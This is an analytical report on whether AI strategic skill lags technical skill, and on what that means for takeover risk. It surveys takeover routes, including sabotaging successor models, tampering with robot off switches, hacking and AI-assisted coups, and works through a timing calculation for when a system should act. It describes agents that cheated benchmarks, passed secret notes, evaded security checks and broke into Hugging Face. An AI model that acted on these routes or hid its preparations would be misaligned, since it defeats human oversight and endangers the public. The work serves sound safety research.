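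Designers of these tests have to choose between realism and repeatability. Suppliers played by a language model can haggle about anything, but they may answer the same email differently the next time. Suppliers that follow fixed rules give every model the same conditions, but most tests that use them leave out bargaining. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tries to combine negotiation with repeatable costs. The businesses in these tests are also small. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys such tests, and the largest businesses it lists are a single supermarket and a group of four online shops that share a warehouse.

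### Simulated nuclear crises

International crises are closer to the conflicts a takeover might involve. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each leader announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

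Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The samples are small, but such a large reversal suggests that a model's strategic skill in one situation does not reliably predict its skill in another that looks similar.

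Most games ended in a knockout, and the side with the higher status at the end won the rest. A model could therefore win the tournament with play that most governments would consider reckless, and a leader who prevented a nuclear war by giving way could lose to one who risked it and got lucky. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance.

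Payne argues that the models deceived spontaneously and reasoned in sophisticated ways about their opponents' beliefs. The models did signal restraint while preparing to attack, but the instructions required them to assess the opponent's intentions and predict its next move every turn, and the game let them announce one thing and do another. The study is good evidence that models can deceive and reason about opponents when a procedure leads them through the steps, but weaker evidence that they would think to do so unaided.

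No people played, so the games can't show whether the models were better or worse than human leaders. An earlier study that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was framed. They also did not properly account for differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in a strategist. Those models are now several generations old, and aggression alone doesn't prove that a player is bad at achieving its goals.

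### Long projects with no set method

Unlike games and simulations, where the designers decide what a model can do, many real projects have a clear goal but no list of permitted moves. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she scored these predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

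| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: apparently achieved | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a short film of festival standard: not achieved |
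| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal: unclear, but achieved "in spirit" |

The wedding is the closest of these to a strategic project. The planner has to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and photographers for months, and change the plan when someone fails to deliver. A mistake can't be undone on the day. Cotra thought AI's lack of reliability and judgment would cause trouble in a project of this size. She found no example of an AI planning a wedding from start to finish, although a company that could offer this service would have good reason to. She thought AI had every skill needed to plan the birthday party, but she found no documented case of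 an AI combining them.

AI agents have shown a similar weakness in research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach. But the rejections resemble METR's finding that maintainers reject much of the AI-written code that passes its tests.

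Newer models still have trouble with judgment. In an assessment quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic tested how much its Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, helped expert teams with biological research. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", as in earlier models. Mythos cited papers that were only superficially relevant and exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

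### Whether progress is slower than in code

Useful work in Anthropic's test nearly doubled between the two models, but the failures of judgment persisted. This fits Greenblatt's view that taste improves more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. However, Anthropic described the failures without counting them, so they may have become less frequent.

Cotra's scores also suggest that progress is uneven. In August, mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while logistics was roughly on track. According to the commentator Zvi in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis by late November, in a form that a computer can check. However, Cotra's scores measure each field against her expectations for it, so the two fields could have improved equally quickly if she had expected faster progress in logistics.

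Forecasting is the best evidence against the view that AI's strategic skill is improving more slowly than its technical skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in which the best model tested was GPT-4.5, projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute's July results have weaknesses, but they put the date slightly earlier. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported a projection that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and the AI and professional teams were almost level by summer 2026.

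Fast progress in forecasting doesn't necessarily mean fast progress in judgment. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI's judgment is generally worse than ours, but that AI makes up for this by doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. Developers can also train models on past events, so the rapid improvement is compatible with the third premise, that current training mainly improves what a program can check.

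The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month. OpenAI's and xAI's newer models earn far more than their older ones, but Anthropic's have hardly improved since Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5, which could be chance because results vary a good deal between runs, but Anthropic's scores show no sign of the steady rise seen at the other two companies.

Without a human score, we can't compare these dollar amounts with progress in code. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the balance roughly doubled, from about $7,500 to $15,500. If a competent shopkeeper would make $12,000 in the same simulation, AI went from well below the human level to above it. If the shopkeeper would make $60,000, AI only went from about an eighth of the human level to about a quarter. The same results could mean that the lag in skill level has disappeared or that most of it remains.

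Simulation results can also mislead if the model realises that it is in a simulation. A Chinese report on Andon Labs' later results, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was being tested. It recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, and when a supplier went bankrupt, it assumed this was a trap. It bargained weakly, missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and came twelfth. In the same month it led a broad index of AI ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

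Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Fable's low rank may come from its suspicions, poor business sense or both. A trial with real suppliers and money would help to separate the two causes, but it would have to last a year to cover the same period as the simulation, and newer models would have replaced Fable by then.

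## Routes to takeover that need little politics or persuasion

Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers have described several ways people could lose control to AI that rely mainly on engineering, hacking or people's own choices. If any of these would work, a takeover does not require strategic superiority, and the weaknesses of current AI systems in planning and keeping alliances would provide less safety than the four premises suggest.

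A mainly technical route may still need some strategy. The AI systems might have to choose the right moment to act, hide their preparations, coordinate with one another and predict how people will respond. The more a route depends on these skills, the more a lag in them would protect against it.

### Superiority in research and industry

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt argued that AI could transform the world without being much good at politics if it were very good at designing chips, building chip factories, running other factories, designing and operating robots, and developing better AI.

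Greenblatt describes an "industrial explosion" in which AI systems design better robots, the robots build more factories, and the factories produce more robots and more chips to run more AI systems. By then, AI might be doing huge amounts of research that people struggle to understand.

Patel restated the argument by saying that someone who wanted to transform the 18th century could learn how to influence the British Parliament, or could simply start building steamships, telegraphs and Maxim guns (early machine guns). Greenblatt agreed that this was basically his point.

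The comparison leaves out how the visitor would get the steamships. Building them in 18th-century Britain would take iron, coal, a shipyard, hundreds of workers and someone to pay for it all. Richard Trevithick, Patel's example of an inventor without power, had a revolutionary steam engine and still died poor. An AI system that had to bargain for every factory would face the same problem. The problem would be much smaller if companies and governments built automated factories for their own benefit and let AI run them, which many would have good reason to do.

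AI could also transform the world without controlling it, for example by running every factory in a country exactly as the owners wished. A takeover would require the systems to have aims that their owners don't share and to use the factories to pursue them. Greenblatt described how this might happen in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2025. In the story he thought might be the most plausible, "humans give the AIs everything they need". AI systems cure diseases and expand industry, and people conclude that all has gone well. Meanwhile, the systems sabotage the experiments that would reveal their real aims. They act openly only if people get in their way, and only once their advantage is overwhelming.

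This route would take little persuasion, because people would hand over the factories willingly. It would take a lot of patience, though, because many systems would have to keep up the deception for years, through several generations of models. Some of that deception, such as falsifying an experiment, would take more technical skill than social skill.

Greenblatt also described a faster version, in which AI invents military technology so advanced that it doesn't need to wait. Such an advantage could make most strategy unnecessary. But he acknowledged that people disagree about how much thinking alone helps with a takeover, because physical limits may slow even a brilliant designer.

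### Control of AI development

AI systems could also gain influence by shaping the models that come after them. A company might let AI write most of its code, run its experiments and report the results, until the work is too fast and too extensive for staff to check. Some of the systems could then give the next model aims that nobody at the company intended, and the company could deploy that model throughout the economy.

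This route uses AI research, a skill that AI companies are trying especially hard to train. It may also need less coordination than an open revolt. Greenblatt pointed out on the podcast that only the systems that shape the next model's values would have to take part. Those systems might not start out wanting power. He imagined AI systems that struggle to build a better model and look for a way to fake success. They might give the next model misaligned values simply because those values would help them succeed at their current task.

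Traits can also pass from one model to the next by accident. According to Greenblatt, researchers at Google DeepMind noticed that their models constantly described themselves as failures, and traced the habit to data used early in training. The habit persisted even after they removed every example that looked like depression. Greenblatt was recalling the case from memory, and gloominess is very different from plotting a takeover. But the case suggests that developers can fail to remove a trait even when they know about it.

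Deliberate sabotage would still require an AI system to conceal what it was doing and make a difficult prediction about whether the aims it hid in the next model would survive further training and testing. Developers can't reliably give a model the values they want, and an AI system trying to pass on its own values would face the same difficulty. If its research judgment is as poor as Baig and colleagues' results suggest, it might produce a successor that shares neither its aims nor the company's. The sabotage would then have failed, but people could still lose control of the successor.

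Even a model with hidden aims has no power over anyone until it controls something that matters, such as money, factories or weapons.

### Robots and armed forces

In the scenario Greenblatt calls a "sudden robot coup", two rival powers each build a vast robot army because the other is doing so. They install off switches, but the AI systems tamper with the switches or bypass them, and then all the robots act at once. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that this would not take very superhuman abilities. The AI systems wouldn't have to persuade anyone to build the armies, because the governments would already want them.

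Reliable switches are hard to design because they must respond to a signal from far away, and the AI systems must be unable to tamper with them or block the signal.

A robot coup depends heavily on timing and coordination. If a tenth of the robots revolt while the rest obey orders, the government will probably win and then redesign the others. Human plotters risk approaching someone who reports them, whereas AI systems might avoid recruiting people. But on the podcast, Patel doubted that billions of systems from different companies would join in, since a system that learned to work for one firm has no obvious reason to support a general uprising. Greenblatt replied that models from different companies partly share origins, and that companies might let their systems share a memory that people can't read. He also imagined a revolt without prior agreement, in which one system starts and the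 others decide it is a good time to join.

Systems that joined in this way would not need a long conspiracy, but each would have to judge very quickly whether enough others would follow. A wrong guess could leave the first few exposed.

The robots would also need power, repairs and replacements after the fight. Greenblatt said an AI that tried to do without human society would need its own industrial base, run by robots or by people loyal to it. Without one, it could win and then be unable to keep itself running.

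### Cyber capability

Hacking requires no army and is one of the easiest skills to check automatically. An AI system could break into computers and use them to run copies of itself, steal money and secrets, or gain access to essential services.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described an OpenAI disclosure that AI systems inside the company had broken into a tool for managing software and used it to leave one another secret notes, which helped them do well on evaluations. AI systems evidently don't need much diplomacy to coordinate when they all have similar tasks.

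The systems were worse at staying hidden. OpenAI took more than a month to catch them, but the scheme eventually made the tool fail, which a careful conspirator would have tried to avoid. Patel also discussed a break-in by OpenAI's AI at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He speculated that the AI was trying to get the answers to a test, and that its focus on one item helped Hugging Face recognise the intruder as an AI.

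Breaking into a system is also easier than keeping control of it, because the owners can disconnect machines, restore backups and run some equipment by hand. To hold a national power grid, an AI would have to prevent this with force or a credible threat, and both require strategy. Hacking alone is therefore better suited to escape, theft and disruption than to lasting control. It could still make other routes easier. Greenblatt suggested, for example, that cyberattacks might disrupt the human response to a robot coup.

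### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition might cause this. A firm replaces workers with AI because AI does the job better or more cheaply, and its rivals have to do the same or lose business. Governments automate their offices and armed forces because a state that relies on people may fall behind one that doesn't. Each decision can make sense on its own, and each AI system may do exactly what its users ask.

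Institutions serve people partly because they need them, so people could lose influence if AI meets those needs instead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, so even a dictator needs enough of them to cooperate. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines could ignore its citizens far more.

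Sharing the profits might not solve this. If a government gave everyone a generous income from AI-generated wealth, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worst case, AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single AI system or event. A lack of cunning in AI would therefore not prevent it.

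However, a lag in strategic skill could slow it down, because firms and ministries would have reason to keep people in jobs that AI does badly, perhaps as chief executives, negotiators and generals. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mostly on AI replacing workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and technical skill might be enough to replace many of them. The lag could then produce a country where a few people still make the important decisions and hardly need anyone else.

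### Humans who supply the strategy

Those few people might use AI to seize power for themselves, a danger Davidson and colleagues (2025) examine in their work on *AI-enabled coups*. A political or military leader already has contacts, authority and an understanding of the country's politics, and AI can supply technical skill and an enormous amount of labour. In an ordinary coup, the plotters need many soldiers and officials, any of whom may warn the government or refuse to help. Plotters with AI systems that obeyed them would need far fewer of these people.

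If a person supplies the political judgment, a lag in AI's own judgment is hardly an obstacle. A coup of this kind would put people in control, so it would not be an AI takeover, but it could turn into one. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, which would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power instead. The commenter added that if AI seized a country and then handed power to the person who had ordered the coup, that would be some evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it follow instructions.

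AI systems that planned to betray the plotters would have to hide their plan until the coup was under way. They would not have to win over the army or choose a political opening, because the plotters would already have done both.

### How much strategy each route still needs

The table compares the strategic demands of the six routes. Its entries are judgments, since nobody can test a takeover.

| Route | Choosing the moment | Hiding preparations | Coordinating AI systems | Predicting the human response |
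|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and industry | Matters less as the technical lead grows | For years, if the owners would object | Across many factories | Whether owners will keep handing over work |
| AI development | Before another model replaces the system | From staff, monitors and later tests | Only among systems that shape the next model | How staff will test and retrain the next model |
| Robots and armed forces | Critical | Until the attack | Across most of the robots | Whether people can stop the robots or outlast them |
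| Hacking | Before defenders fix the weakness | For as long as the access must last | Little for a single break-in | Whether people will disconnect the machines |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Human-led coup | Mostly up to the plotters | From the plotters, if AI means to betray them | Mostly on the plotters' orders | Mostly up to the plotters |

These routes depend very little on winning people over, so a lag in persuasion or coalition-building would give only limited protection. The need to predict how people would respond is harder to avoid, and it requires conditional forecasts, which AI has been weaker at. For example, an AI system planning a coup would need to know how people would react to something that has never happened.

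The AI would also have to decide how long to wait. Greenblatt and his host discussed both sides in the 80,000 Hours interview. A system that waits may come to control more robots and a larger share of the economy, but a newer model with other aims may replace it, or people may improve their defences.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance in two years. If there is a 50% risk that people replace or catch it in the meantime, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so it does better to wait. If that risk is 80%, waiting gives it only a 12% chance, so it does better to act now. The choice depends on predicting what developers and governments will do over two years, a kind of judgment that is hard to train. A system so advanced that it would almost certainly succeed on either date would not need to predict this well.

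### Whether people would notice and react

States and companies will probably respond to all this. Patel expects AI to cause smaller disasters long before it could take over. If an AI killed 1,000 people to raise quarterly profits, for example, he hopes society would insist on solving the problem before developing AI any further.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they contain feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, which may bring down even a sound bank. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off political movements and serious conflict before such AI exists.

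Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. A country that limits AI on its own may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

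Greenblatt thinks there may well be warnings, but that people could respond badly to them. The United States and China might both know they had not fixed the problem and still carry on because each feared the other. Developers might train away the incidents they can see without removing the cause. In a sudden attack, even a correct warning could come too late, because people would have to shut down the computers immediately. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover of any kind by 2040 at around 35% to 40%. Patel ended their conversation more worried about destructive cheating by AI, but still not convinced that a takeover was very likely.

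Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition but doesn't claim it would succeed. He expects some people to mobilise against AI and others to mobilise against them, which could slow, reverse or suddenly change AI's course. Opposition has the best chance while people can still go on strike, refuse orders or cut off the electricity. Gradual disempowerment would give them years to do so, but no obvious moment to start. A robot coup would be impossible to miss, but by then AI might already have replaced the workers who could strike and the soldiers who could refuse orders.

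## Speed, many copies and human-level judgment as substitutes

Strikes and refused orders are powerful because governments and companies need so many people. AI systems could match those numbers, since anyone with enough computers can run as many copies of a model as they like. So another objection to the argument for a lag is that ordinary human strategy might be enough for a takeover if millions of systems applied it at high speed.

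### A population of human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being more capable than people, if there were enough of them. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and nothing more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

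People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would need a base safe from shutdown. The copies might use threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers in their own names. They might also use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do the company's work.

Karnofsky gives a good reason to doubt that a takeover needs superhuman strategy. But he doesn't show that AIs could take over if their strategic and social skills lagged behind their technical skill, because the AI remote workers in his scenario can already manage staff, negotiate and recognise a bad plan about as well as people can. Copying an AI that programmed brilliantly but planned like a beginner would produce several hundred million AIs with the same weakness. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would work together against people.

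Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence instead combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any that exists today. Bostrom expects collectives to do best on problems that divide into parts, where members can work in parallel and check each solution separately. Writing software often meets those conditions, but building a political coalition rarely does.

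Noah Smith makes a more recent version of the argument in the Noahpinion post *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He thinks current AI combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with the memory and speed that computers already had. It can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and never needs to sleep. He suspects AI may never have much better judgment than the wisest people, because people may already be close to the limit. Even so, he bets that today's AI could take control of the planet if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI.

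Smith's three conditions would give AI systems most of what they need to survive without people, so we can infer little from his bet about how much strategy they would need to meet those conditions. His evidence also comes mainly from science, where a researcher can usually test an idea before relying on it.

### Repeated tries

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If k copies try independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

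1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a program can recognise the right answer, running 100 copies of a model that nearly always fails gives an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. Smith quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says AI can now go through a thousand problems and solve the easiest ones, which people would not do systematically.

Suppose 100 copies each write a plan for finding the 51 votes a bill needs. About two of the plans would work, but nobody can tell which. Picking one at random gives about a 2% chance of success, the same as asking a single copy for a plan.

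A mediocre reviewer helps a little. Suppose it accepts every good plan but also 10% of the bad ones. If it accepts about two good plans for every ten bad ones, a random choice among them has about a 17% chance of working. Generating a million more plans would not improve those odds, but a better reviewer would.

The assumption that copies fail independently is also a strong one. If a model fails because it doesn't know that two senators are old enemies, every copy will probably fail for the same reason.

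Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that an AI's best performance matters most when one success is enough, and its worst when one failure could be catastrophic. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard failed attempts, but a party leader who insults an ally can't take it back.

### Averaging many opinions

Copies could also pool their judgments. If 1,000 copies estimate how likely a senator is to vote yes, their random errors largely cancel out in the average. Their shared errors do not. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation r, averaging n judges leaves this fraction of a single judge's error variance:

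r + (1 − r) / n.

The table turns this into the number of fully independent judges who would be equally accurate.

| Copies | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent judges, and a million would be worth no more. The 0.5 figure is only an illustration. Human advisers share errors too, especially if they read the same newspapers, but copies of one model have identical weights. An AI system could reduce the correlation by giving its copies different information or by consulting models from other companies, though those models might be less likely to keep its plans secret.

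### Attempts that people might notice

Repeated tries are most useful when failure has no consequences. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that 100 attempts all go unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

How much a system gains from making many attempts depends on how fast people respond. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of detection, and people stop all further attempts once they notice one. If the system makes its attempts one at a time, its chance of succeeding unnoticed is at most about 28%, however long it continues. If it makes 100 attempts at once and they all finish before anyone reacts, the chance that at least one works is about 87%, even though someone will almost certainly notice.

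Speed and many copies help an AI more with a break-in that takes minutes than with a political campaign that takes years. In a campaign, a clumsy offer to one legislator can warn opponents on the first day, which leaves them the rest of the campaign to respond.

### What speed can and cannot hurry

Suppose a coalition negotiation takes a year, with ten weeks of planning and 42 weeks of waiting for other people to meet, consult and reply. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person could finish the planning in under two hours, but the negotiation would still take 42 weeks.

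An AI's speed doesn't change the date of an election, and trust also takes time to build. A partner learns that someone's promises are reliable by seeing them keep one when breaking it would have benefited them, and those occasions arise only over time. Having many copies shortens some of the waiting. A human negotiator might need a month to meet 30 wavering members, whereas copies could talk to all 30 on the same morning. But members who received different offers would soon compare them.

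Preparation is much easier to speed up. Before the first meeting, copies could read every speech the members have given, draft answers to hundreds of objections, and rehearse the negotiation thousands of times, although the rehearsals would be only as good as their simulated politicians. During a conversation, speed lets a model make far more claims than a person could, which seems to explain its lead over human debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

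Reacting quickly may be the biggest advantage. If a rival party splits at 9:00, copies of an AI could work out new offers and contact both factions by 9:05, while the human parties are still arranging a meeting. But acting that fast leaves little time to notice a mistake.

Copies could also use their speed to improve AI itself, including its judgment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that once AI research is fully automated, he would probably expect AI to beat people at every job within a year. If he is right, the copies would be limited to human-level judgment for only a short time.

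### Errors in teams of agents

Larger teams have more chances to make mistakes. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a plan, each part has a 5% chance of a serious error, and any such error makes the plan fail. The plan then fails about 40% of the time. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, it fails about 12% of the time.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a model of this kind to show why a central coordinator can help. It also cites another study that measured error rates at 17.2 times a single agent's when agents worked independently, but only 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures combine very different tasks, so they don't test the model directly or predict how a particular team would do.

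*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 agent configurations on six benchmarks. The number of turns grew as a power law with team size, so each doubling of the team multiplied it by about the same factor. One type of team, called a hybrid, averaged 44.3 turns, 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

The researchers found no clear relationship between error amplification and performance after controlling for other factors. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results on data not used to fit it, so we can't use it to predict confidently how well a large team would do. They also gave every system about the same total amount of reasoning. Their comparison therefore measures the loss from dividing a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents, whereas adding Karnofsky's copies would increase the total.

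How much extra copies help depends on the task. Ten copies can look up ten members' voting records in the time one copy takes to look up one. But they have to see how people react to the first concession before choosing the second, so extra copies do little to shorten a long series of political moves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents worked together without permission. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark and intended each agent to work alone. Many received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and some began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

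The agents organised themselves quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 of them had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another that had far more time left, which then sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them. The agents also developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing one another's plans, and later used digital signatures to prove who had sent a message.

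Some of this coordination was sensible. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it stopped responding. A teammate checked how others had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and restored the file. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. Recruiters sometimes pressured reluctant agents to keep their promises to run these experiments. METR did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others, which is a common problem in human groups.

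This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can coordinate in large numbers, but it is weaker evidence that they could build a coalition with people. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and were looking for the same kind of cheat. The internal model may also have had practice, because OpenAI reports that the model was in training when agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board.

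### Where the agents' judgment failed

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent most of their effort dealing with that check. METR understands that OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, as Patel had guessed.

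Their mistake was understandable, and a person might have made it too, because the instructions also said that they would fail if they used any other method. But more than a thousand agents did not correct the error across tens of thousands of messages, as we would expect if most of them were copies of one model relying on the same document.

The agents did correct some other mistakes. When one used very little data to predict when their computers would next reset, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Agents hurried their plans because of a later prediction, but the resets did not come when expected. Haste also weakened the veto system. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

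By July 13 the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Many had stopped running early on July 12, probably because of something outside their control, so they might have got further with more time. METR thinks the agents reached some technical milestones that a single agent could not have reached, but finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

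### Waiting for people and being noticed

Having hundreds of copies could not make people respond to the agents any sooner. On July 10, some agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face. A few requests succeeded, but others went unanswered. Early the next morning, an agent found a technical way to get private data without waiting for permission, and hundreds of others switched to that approach.

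One agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner directly. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. The agents were therefore not using every social tactic available to them, unlike the agent in AISI's tests that invented identities to pressure a maintainer.

The large number of agents also made them conspicuous. On June 27, before the attack, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity linked to an earlier ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but decided they didn't need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use then led to the July 4 tool failure that Patel described. OpenAI took the tool offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7.

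Agents had a new message board the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from that episode until July 19. The June alert had not stopped the agents because the people who saw it did not recognise how serious the behaviour was. A calculation that assumes an attempt ends once it is detected can therefore overstate how much monitoring improves safety.

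In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gives her personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the AI cheating known six months earlier to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within six months, AI agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside such a company. But she says the agents in this incident were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan. They often tried to avoid automatic security checks but rarely seemed concerned about people finding out. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling human investigators, but the incident did not test this.

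The investigation itself relied on many copies of a model. METR and its colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the material. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and covered more than people could have in the time.

The investigators also found that these AI analysts had worse judgment than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could check only part of the analysts' work, and warns that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

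## What a period of uneven competence would mean for risk

If AI's technical skill exceeds its strategic skill for a while, whole companies and governments could end up relying, as the Hugging Face investigators did, on AI that works fast but has poor judgment. They might use that period to prepare for more dangerous systems, or they might hand important work to AI that does it badly.

### How long the gap might last

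On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt gave a median date of about 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research, and about 2033 for AI that beats people at every job. The second milestone includes politics, and Dwarkesh Patel's example was an AI that could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas. The two medians are two or three years apart, but Greenblatt also said that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the second milestone to follow, probably within a year.

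Both statements can be true, because the difference between two medians is not the same as the median difference. The table shows five invented, equally likely futures.

| AI research automated | AI beats people at every job | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 1 |
| 2031 | 2035 | 4 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 1 |
| 2036 | 2037 | 1 |

The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, yet the gap lasts one year in four of the five futures.

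Greenblatt expects a short gap because he thinks automated research could produce four or five years of progress, at today's pace, in a single year. Reed thinks AI will not gain other skills until companies deploy it throughout the economy. He gives no figure, but he expects the unevenness to last longer than we predict, even if we allow for our tendency to underestimate it.

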